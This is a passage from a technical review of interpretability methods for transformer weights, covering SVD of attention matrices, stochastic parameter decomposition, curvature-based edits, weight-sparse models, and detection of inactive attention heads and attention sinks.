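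A matrix that looks random can also be essential. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% when every layer was trained. They then removed singular values from those two layers in both networks until 80% of their sum was gone. The fully trained network kept an accuracy of 50%, while the one with frozen layers fell to chance because its later layers had come to depend on the details of the random matrices. So if a direction matches the baseline, training did not shape it much, but removing it may still harm the model.

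### Small singular values and LASER

These results seem to contradict LASER, a method that Sharma, Ash and Misra proposed in 2023. LASER reduces selected matrices in selected layers to low rank, which sometimes improves a model's answers. Hsu and colleagues had reported in 2022 that small singular values were important.

Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Hsu's team had fine-tuned their models before removing anything, while LASER's evaluation involved no extra fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues tested this explanation with a BERT model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs when they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but dropped sharply when they removed the smallest tenth afterwards. They conclude that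 fine-tuning stores much of what it learns in the small singular values. They also suggest that removing these could improve reasoning by undoing some side effects of alignment training, at the risk of undoing the alignment itself.

The experiment supports testing a compressed model in the form in which people will use it. It is weaker as an explanation, because fine-tuning after the removal can repair the damage, so the small values might have mattered just as much before fine-tuning. Measuring the damage immediately after removal, in both the original and the fine-tuned model, would show whether they did. Pythia's small MLP values also mattered without any fine-tuning for a task.

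The results from LASER and from Staats and colleagues may not conflict much. LASER searches for matrices where removing small singular values helps on a particular set of questions, while Staats and colleagues removed them from every matrix of a type and measured the average loss. Removing them everywhere could do harm even if removing them from one well-chosen matrix helps. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that removing well-chosen heads helped.

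To find what fine-tuning changed, it is more direct to subtract the old matrix from the new one and decompose the difference. Gentile and colleagues did this after fine-tuning CLIP on pictures of flowers, and the leading directions of the difference had labels such as "alpine flowers". The singular directions of the matrices themselves had hardly changed.

### Directions that the method imposes

SVD returns perpendicular directions whether or not the model uses perpendicular ones. Imagine a head that copies names and places. It reads names along a unit vector $r$ and writes them along $a$, and it reads places along $s$ and writes them along $b$. The outputs $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, but names and places have similar embeddings, so $r\cdot s = 0.5$. The matrix is $ar^{\top} + bs^{\top}$, and its singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The output directions that go with them are

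$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Suppose a head does two things, one for names and one for places, and SVD returns one direction that means "a name or a place" and another that means "a name rather than a place". Both directions would probably give readable token lists, but neither matches one of the two things the head does, and deleting either would disturb both. SVD also can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, so if a head with 64 dimensions handles hundreds of kinds of token, at least some singular directions must be mixtures. Methods that learn weight components from the model's behaviour don't require the components to be perpendicular.

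Singular directions are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. If two values are exactly equal, any rotation of the two directions within their plane gives an equally valid SVD. If they are close, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions a lot. For example, the singular directions of $\mathrm{diag}(1.01, 1)$ are the two axes. Changing both off-diagonal zeros to 0.01 rotates them by 32 degrees but barely changes the matrix's output.

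A head's leading singular values are often far enough apart that the individual directions are stable, but directions inside the random range are always unstable. The 1,024 × 4,096 matrix above would have about a thousand singular values between 0.64 and 1.92, with an average gap of about 0.001, so there is no point in interpreting a single direction from the middle of that range. The space spanned by a group of directions with close singular values is much more stable than the directions themselves, as long as a clear gap separates the group's singular values from the neighbouring ones.

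### A procedure for testing singular directions

1. Build the right matrix. Multiply the normalization gains into it, and use $W_{QK}$ or $W_{OV}$, not their factors. With rotary encoding, repeat the analysis at several distances.
2. Make a random baseline by simulation. Shuffle the entries within each column of $W_Q$ and of $W_K$, multiply the shuffled matrices, and record the singular values. A hundred repetitions show the range that chance produces, and they avoid having to find the correct formula for a product. Values outside that range mark directions that training shaped. The others stay on the list, because the model may rely on them anyway.
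3. Weight by the inputs. Run calibration text through the model, collect the vectors that enter the matrix, and rank the directions by $\sigma_i^2\,v_i^{\top}Cv_i$. If a few directions of $WC^{1/2}$ explain the output much better than the same number from $W$, use those instead. For QK directions, measure how much each term of the attention score varies across the tokens that a position can attend to.
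4. Ablate each direction on text that played no part in the ranking. Subtracting $\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}$ from the matrix is zero ablation, and fixing $v_i\cdot x$ at its average is mean ablation. Report both the KL divergence and the change in loss, and remove directions with nearly equal singular values as a group.
5. Compare with random directions in the same output space. For a random unit vector $r$ in the space an OV matrix writes to, subtracting $rr^{\top}W$ removes everything the head writes along $r$. A single random direction takes out about 1/64 of the output of a 64-dimensional head on average, while a leading singular direction might take out a third, so it would do more damage even if it had no special role. The fair control removes enough random directions to take out the same share of the output.

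## Weight components learned from how the model uses them

*Parameter decomposition* writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces and searches for a sum in which the model needs as few pieces as possible on any one input. Unlike singular directions, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* builds its strict standard for unimportant components into training. The original model stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the components and some small networks that estimate when each component matters.

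1. Write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{\top}$. Like a singular direction, piece $c$ reads along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. But the pieces need not be perpendicular, and $C$ can exceed the rank of $W$.
2. Estimate a *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. At 0, one can remove the piece wholly or partly without changing the output. At 1, the piece has to stay intact. Measuring this directly would take far too many ablations, so a small MLP for each piece estimates it from how strongly the input lies along $V_c$.
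3. Draw a random number $\epsilon_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece, and multiply the piece by the mask $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,\epsilon_c$. The mask always lies between $g_c$ and 1.
4. Run the model with the masked matrices $W'$ and compare its output with the original's.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance networks to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\Big(W_{ij}-\sum_c U_{i,c}V_{j,c}\Big)^2}_{\text{faithfulness}}, \qquad \underbrace{D\big(f(x\,|\,W'),\,f(x\,|\,W)\big)}_{\text{reconstruction}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

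$N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the KL divergence for a language model. The faithfulness loss makes the pieces add up to the original weights, and the reconstruction loss makes the masked model behave like the original. Without the sparsity loss, giving every piece an importance of 1 would be a perfect solution, because the masks would never remove anything.

The random numbers rule out a trivial solution described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). If the masks were equal to the importances, one could invent a separate piece for every training text, whose only function is to reproduce the model's output on that text, and give it an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more piece, with an importance of 0 on every text, would make the sum equal $W$. This lookup table would score perfectly without explaining anything about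 the model. It fails with random masks because the pieces for all the other texts stay partly switched on and distort the output.

With random masks, pieces whose effects cancel also count as important. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

### An example with two pieces

SVD mixed the two functions of the head that copies names and places. That head has the matrix $W = ar^{\top} + bs^{\top}$. Names lie along $r$ and places along $s$, with $r\cdot s = 0.5$, and the outputs $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. Suppose the next layer has two neurons that take the head's output $y$ and compute $\max(0,\, a\cdot y - 0.5)$ and $\max(0,\, b\cdot y - 0.5)$.

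On a name, the head writes $y = a + 0.5b$. The name neuron outputs 0.5. The place neuron outputs 0, because its threshold removes the 0.5 that comes only from names resembling places. Multiplying the places piece $bs^{\top}$ by any $m$ between 0 and 1 changes $b\cdot y$ to $0.5m$, which never exceeds the threshold, so the places piece has importance 0 on a name. The names piece $ar^{\top}$ has importance 1, because reducing it at all lowers the name neuron's output. If both random numbers are 0.3, the masks are 1 for the names piece and 0.3 for the places piece, and the neurons still output 0.5 and 0.

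On the same name, the larger singular direction writes $0.75a + 0.75b$ and the smaller one writes $0.25a - 0.25b$. Without the smaller one, both neurons output 0.25, and without the larger one, both output 0. The model needs both singular directions for every name and place but only one learned piece for each, so the sparsity loss is lower for the learned pieces.

Stochastic decomposition works in small networks whose structure is known. One of them stores five features in two dimensions, so its matrix has at most two singular directions, but the method recovered all five features almost exactly. When the researchers inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which treats all inputs alike, the method correctly split it into two pieces that are nearly always needed, rather than one for each feature. Results for the toy networks with several layers depended on the random seed.

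Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method's predecessor, failed the identity-matrix test. Each of its components is as large as the whole network, which takes a lot of memory. It estimates importance from gradients and keeps a fixed number of components on each input, a number one rarely knows in advance. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) explains that local loss landscape decomposition reconstructs gradients instead of weights. For each input, it takes the gradient of a divergence between outputs, then looks for a few directions in weight space that add up to that gradient. These directions can have rank above one.

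### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied a modified version of the method to a whole language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million of those parameters. They made two main changes to the method. First, besides random masks, they used masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. Second, they added a penalty on how often a piece is important, because some pieces had two unrelated functions, one for inputs along $V_c$ and another for inputs in the opposite direction.

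The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 of them ended up with an average importance above one in a million. The share of pieces left over doesn't show how much of the model is unused, because they chose how many pieces to allow. On an average token, 205 pieces had an importance above zero. Storing 205 pieces takes 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from.

| Pieces kept | Loss (nats) | Share of training that gives the original model the same loss |
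|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only about 2% of the pieces in use on each token raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which is a good result. But the pieces marked as unimportant clearly still help, since together they lower the loss from 2.94 to 2.72. Random masks give a lower loss than complete removal because, on average, they leave half of each unimportant piece in place.

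The decomposition did less well in the worst-case test. The masks could reduce each piece only as far as its importance allowed, so in theory they should not have changed the model's output. But the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of gradient ascent and 40.2 nats after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too much to ask, since a search can always add up many tiny, unrelated effects. They also think a better decomposition could be much more robust.

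They also compared the pieces with transcoders as replacements for all four MLPs. The pieces gave a lower loss for the same number of active elements. Much of this advantage came from the training objective, because transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations, not the final output. When the researchers trained and tested every method on a range of objectives, the pieces no longer had a clear lead, although they generalized better to objectives they had not been trained on.

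An earlier web version of the paper, by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), describes a test of whether the pieces make sense to a reader. A language model was given several texts that activated the same piece and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. It did about as well with these pieces as with ordinary transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

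Many pieces in the attention matrices have an obvious theme, such as the word "it" or forms of the verb "to be". Most query and key pieces have nonzero weights in all six heads, which suggests that the heads share work. If they do, ablating one head at a time would divide the importance of one computation among several heads.

The decomposition doesn't yet explain how the pieces interact inside the MLPs' nonlinear functions. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to trace the flow of information between pieces, but gradients can underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax. They also have no general measure of how simple a piece is. The model they decomposed has 67 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model.

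### Directions from the curvature of the loss

Another way to choose the directions from data takes less compute because it doesn't require training any pieces. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss's second derivative with respect to the weights. If the loss curves steeply along some direction in weight space, a small change to the weights in that direction raises the loss a lot.

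For one matrix $W$, they collect two averages over about 20 million tokens: $C = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$ from the inputs, as in the input-weighted SVD, and $G = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]$ from the gradients $\delta$ of the loss at the output. If $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $C$, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are those of $G$, then

$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\; u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature along } u_iv_j^{\top} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j.$$

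This approximation, called K-FAC, is close to the Fisher formula for singular directions, but it averages the input and output factors separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas the Fisher formula averages their product. K-FAC takes much less computation but ignores any correlation between the factors.

Merullo and colleagues keep the pairs with the greatest curvature and delete the rest. This ranking leaves out how much of the matrix lies along each pair, which is given by the coefficient $u_i^{\top}Wv_j$. The second-order estimate of the damage from deleting a pair is $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_j(u_i^{\top}Wv_j)^2$, where $\lambda_i\mu_j$ is the curvature. A pair with a curvature of 0.01 and a coefficient of 10 has an estimated damage of 0.5, while a pair with a curvature of 1 and a coefficient of 0.1 has an estimated damage of only 0.005. Ranking by curvature would still delete the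 first pair before the second. An analyst looking for unused directions should include the coefficient.

The edit changed two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and kept 60% of the total curvature. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, but the damage varied greatly by task.

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
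| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edited model mostly retained common facts, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

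Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A memorized passage depends strongly on a few directions, but each passage depends on different ones, so none of them has much curvature when averaged over 20 million tokens. A mechanism that many texts share keeps its curvature in the average. A direction that looks unused because its average curvature is low may therefore still be essential for a few texts.

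It is less clear that curvature gives better directions than SVD. After the curvature edit, the 7B model still recited 3.4% of memorized training passages exactly, compared with 3.0% after a separately tuned SVD edit, which also gave slightly lower perplexity. The evidence for curvature is stronger in an image classifier trained with some deliberately wrong labels. Both edits reduced its recall of the wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit.

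### Models trained with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the raw weights readable from the start. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number kept during training until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Selecting by size is less risky here than in ordinary pruning because the model keeps training and can adapt to the loss of the small weights.

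They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark.

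Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would dilute this average and make the model close the list with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

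Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale interpretable models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think this approach is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

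Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights make sense individually. They removed one MLP weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured

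$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight restored where the rule applies} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with the weight removed} - \text{original loss}}.$$

A good rule has a recovery near 1, meaning that restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes nearly all of the loss increase caused by removing it. Restoring the weight everywhere else should undo almost none of the increase. To be accepted, a rule had to have a recovery of at least 0.75 where it applied and at most 0.25 elsewhere, and it could apply to no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the token is "import" or "from". Removing the weight raised the loss by 0.00042 nats, and restoring it at those two words undid the whole increase.

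| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 version, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones in its abstract. These figures match the results from one new sample. Under the stricter test, the sparse figures fall by roughly half and the dense figures fall to almost zero.

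Part of the gap may arise because a single weight in the dense models does too little for any rule to pass. Few weights in the dense models changed the loss by more than 0.0001 nats when removed, and none in the sample from Pythia did. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the better sparse model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

Some evidence suggests that sparse models can help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. Editing the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results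 are promising, but they cover only two signals in a four-layer model and are far from explaining a large model.

Learned components may also be less necessary for understanding a dense model than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to represent activations with a few active features.

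### Whether the sparsity penalty creates the pieces

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied raw weights partly because they doubted how much learned decompositions reveal about a model. If a decomposition is trained to find sparse pieces, their sparsity may come more from that training than from the model.

The two-piece example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reconstruction loss is the squared error of the two neurons, and the penalty is $\beta g$. If the names piece has an importance $g$ of at least 0.5 on a name, random masks between $g$ and 1 give an average error of $(1-g)^2/3$. The sum of error and penalty is then lowest at $g = 1 - 1.5\beta$, or 0.985 for $\beta = 0.01$. But setting $g$ to 0 gives an error of only 1/6 and no penalty, and this sum is the lowest once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.195. The names piece would then be labeled unimportant although the model needs it. The reconstruction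 loss would be higher as a result, so a count of active pieces means little without that loss.

The objective has also affected the decomposition in practice. In a toy network with 50 neurons and 100 features, attribution-based decomposition split the output matrix into roughly one component per feature. Stochastic decomposition found 50 components that always act together, but it also moved towards one component per feature when the penalty was too strong.

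*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives the most worrying evidence, although it concerns the search for circuits in sparse models and not parameter decomposition. Drori trained sparse models on short stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have built the circuit by choosing what to delete.

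Some circuits for real tasks were also wrong. One search used only sentences that name a man and a woman, where the model had to choose "him" or "her". On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits it found nearly always chose the wrong word.

Drori removed nodes completely and used one fixed set for the whole task, so a search could keep errors that happened to cancel. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition recommends removing random or deliberately harmful subsets instead. The masks in stochastic decomposition and its successor do this, which helps protect these methods against the failure, but the worst-case results for Goodfire's model show that the protection is incomplete.

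Braun and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original number of available pieces, and the number in use stayed about the same. This is also reassuring, because if the penalty were simply cutting the weights ever finer, making more pieces available should have produced more active ones, as it did for transcoders.

Small data sets make the problem worse. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They warn that with so little text, training can add new computations to pieces that the two sentences don't otherwise need. To discourage this, they masked only a random subset of the layers at a time, so the pieces had to work alongside original weights.

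To check the result in the original model, they took pieces of the first layer's MLP that were active only on one athlete's name and removed their directions from GPT-2's weights. The probability of that athlete's sport fell sharply, while the probability of the other athlete's sport was largely unchanged. This is better evidence than a high importance score, because the edited model contains neither the learned masks nor the network that predicts them. Removing random directions that carry the same share of the matrix's output would show how much of the drop is specific to the learned pieces.

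## Finding attention heads that do nothing

In 2019 two groups found that a translation model can lose many of its attention heads and still translate almost as well. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested an English-to-French model, whose encoder reads the English and whose decoder writes the French. They set the output of one head at a time to zero. Zeroing a head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads, and for half of those 8 the translations got better.

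That doesn't mean the other 88 heads were unused. Michel and colleagues also removed heads together, in order of the absolute value of their Taylor importance. With only 20% of the encoder's heads left, the BLEU score fell from 36 to around 30. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the whole translation model, they could remove about 20% of the heads before quality noticeably fell. They could remove 40% from BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a smaller translation model, they found that most heads were about equally important in the first two passes through the training data, but a group of unimportant heads had appeared by the tenth.

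The other group's headline result is more dramatic. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, kept 10 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, they kept 4 and lost 0.25. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and trained the gates to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\sum_i P(g_i \neq 0).$$

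During training, each gate was random and had some probability of being exactly 0, so the penalty was the expected number of heads kept.

But the encoder's weights kept training while the heads disappeared, so the remaining heads could learn to replace the missing ones. Voita and colleagues saw this happen. As the number of heads shrank, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. Their result shows how few heads an encoder needs after retraining, which is useful for compression, but not that the original model left 38 heads unused.

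### Scoring heads and removing them together

A test for unused heads in a finished model leaves the weights alone. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on calibration text and give each head a score that is cheap to compute.
2. Choose a threshold and flag the heads on the inactive side of it.
3. Set all the flagged heads to zero together and measure the damage.
4. Remove the same number of randomly chosen heads and compare.

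*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to compare 12 scores on 14 models. Six of the scores are simple formulas. In the table, $N$ is the number of tokens, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ is the head's output before the output matrix is applied.

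| Score | Formula | Flag the head if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | $\frac1N\sum_i A_{i1}$ | high |
| Average entropy of attention | $-\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$ | low |
| Value norm of the first token | $\lVert v_1\rVert$ | low |
| Average value norm | $\frac1N\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert$ | low |
| Output norm at the last token | $\lVert o_N\rVert$ | low |
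| Average output norm | $\frac1N\sum_i\lVert o_i\rVert$ | low |

The other six divide each of these scores by its average over the $H$ heads in the same layer:

$$\tilde s_h = \frac{s_h}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}s_k}.$$

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call this layer normalization, though it is unrelated to the model's LayerNorm step. It helps because typical sizes vary between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value norm of 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. But a relative score can't reveal a layer in which every head is idle, because equally weak heads would all score 1.

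Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a sink whose value vector has a norm of 0.1, and the remaining 0.05 on tokens whose value vectors have a norm of 2. Its output norm is at most

$$0.95\times0.1 + 0.05\times2 = 0.195,$$

and smaller if the vectors point in different directions. If the average output norm in the layer is 1.5, the ratio is at most 0.13. Taking that maximum, a threshold of 0.1 would keep the head, and a threshold of 0.15 would flag it. More than half of the 0.195 comes from the 5% of attention that doesn't go to the sink.

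If the sink instead has a value norm of 1.5 and the attention is unchanged, the output norm is between 1.325 and 1.525, about average for the layer. Attention to the first token is 0.95 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the head with almost no output from the ordinary one. This score also misses heads that spread their attention over many tokens with tiny value vectors.

### How many heads were inactive

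The 14 models came from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose thresholds that would flag up to about 30% of the heads, then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with five solved examples in each prompt. They recalculated the scores for every prompt, so a head could be removed for one question and kept for the next. The table shows the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The last column uses whichever of the other eleven scores worked best for that model.

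| Model | Attention to first token | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.34% | 8.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The layer-normalized average output norm was the best of the twelve scores for eight of the 14 models. It ranked in the top three for 13 models when accuracy was averaged over the range of thresholds.

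The gap between 4.61% and 12.18% somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the other scores, because one column uses a single score and the other picks the best of eleven after seeing the results. The average also counts one OLMo-2 model four times, as a base model and after each of three stages of fine-tuning. The other ten models average 10.3%. Still, the differences for the OLMo-2 models are so large that picking the best of eleven scores is unlikely to explain them.

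The thresholds help explain why attention to the first token did so badly there. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.077, which flagged heads that gave the first token less than a tenth of their attention. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, flagging the same share required a threshold of 0.265. The flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. With the layer-normalized output norm, the thresholds on three benchmarks were between 0.435 and 0.473, and the flagged heads were in similar layers on all three.

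A threshold of 0.45 is much looser than the 0.1 or 0.15 in the worked example, so it can flag heads that still produce nearly half the average output for their layer. "Inactive" here means that MMLU accuracy stays about the same without the head. A benchmark that scores answer options by likelihood can miss damage to written answers, as Song and colleagues found when they deleted layers.

The score uses a head's output before multiplication by the output matrix, so it also depends on the arbitrary split of scale between the head's value and output matrices. Measuring $\lVert W_O\,o_i\rVert$ instead avoids this.

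### Why heads attend to a sink

A head that puts its attention on a sink adds little to the output, because the sink's value vector is small. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key vector is also unusually short, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Its dot product with almost any query is therefore large, and the key works like a fixed bias towards the first token.

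Guo and colleagues reproduced this in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on sequences in which each character usually depended only on the one before it. But after any of three trigger characters, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned the copying. At triggers, the head attended to the character it had to copy, and everywhere else it attended to the first token.

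Their analysis explains how the sink and its small value vector arise together during training. Where the head isn't needed, anything it writes makes predictions worse, so training moves attention towards the token with the smallest value vector. That token then contributes to more of the head's outputs, so training shrinks its value vector further. In one layer of OLMo 7B, attention to sink tokens rose to more than 90% early in training, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

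Replacing softmax with ReLU, which lets all of a head's attention weights be zero, removed the sinks from the small model. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a head must act only when a trigger appears. It proves that any single-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every position without the trigger. A ReLU attention model can solve the task perfectly without a sink.

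Another solution is to add 1 to the softmax denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

If a head's score $s_{ij}$ is −10 for each of 100 tokens, its weights now sum to 0.0045 instead of 1. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied this version of softmax in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, where it made the irrelevant heads contribute less. The model needed roughly one head for each of the $F$ hidden features it had to detect, so about $H-F$ of its $H$ heads could be removed without much loss. In a language model with this softmax, attention to the first token would be a poor sign of inactivity, because an inactive head wouldn't need to attend to it.

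### Waste or a useful way to do nothing

Researchers disagree about whether attention to sinks is wasted. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) argues that heads with strong sinks absorb surplus attention and that engineers can delete them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they stop tokens from mixing too much.

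Each attention layer replaces part of a token's information with an average over other tokens. If every head did this in every layer, the vectors at different positions would become more and more alike. Sinks limit this mixing because a head that attends mostly to a sink takes in little information from other tokens. Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they left out the special token that normally begins every text.

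They also describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest.

If sinks control mixing, larger models should need more of them, and the larger models in the Llama 3.1 family do have more. The share of heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention on average is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on longer texts also developed more sinks. However, both trends would also appear if large models had more heads than they needed at any one moment.

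Removing the beginning token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in a 120-million-parameter model that had always been trained with this token in first place. This shows that the model depends on the token, but not that it benefits from having many attention sinks. In the same experiments, models with sink rates from 28% to 91% had losses between 2.67 and 2.70 when they received the kind of input they had trained on.

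Sok and colleagues removed heads and left the token in place. They ranked the heads by how much they attended to the first token on MMLU questions. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3 4B and from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma 3 4B. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it fell from 86.1% to 31.7% in Qwen3 and from 39.2% to 26.3% in Gemma. Attention to the first token is still a comparatively good guide to what to prune, because choosing by weight magnitude or by a version of Wanda did even more damage on GSM8K. But many of the deleted heads were clearly doing something that the multiple-choice tests didn't measure.

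The two positions are largely compatible. A head that attends to a sink with a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing at that token, so removing the head there has almost no effect. The sink may still be useful because it lets the head remain inactive until it reaches an apostrophe or a step of arithmetic. Whether an engineer can delete the head depends on whether it ever attends elsewhere on text that matters.

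### Idle on some text or on all of it

Guo and colleagues found many attention heads that are idle on some kinds of text and active on others. Their example is head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, which is idle on Wikipedia and active on computer code. They chose it because the rule for when it is active is unusually easy to describe.

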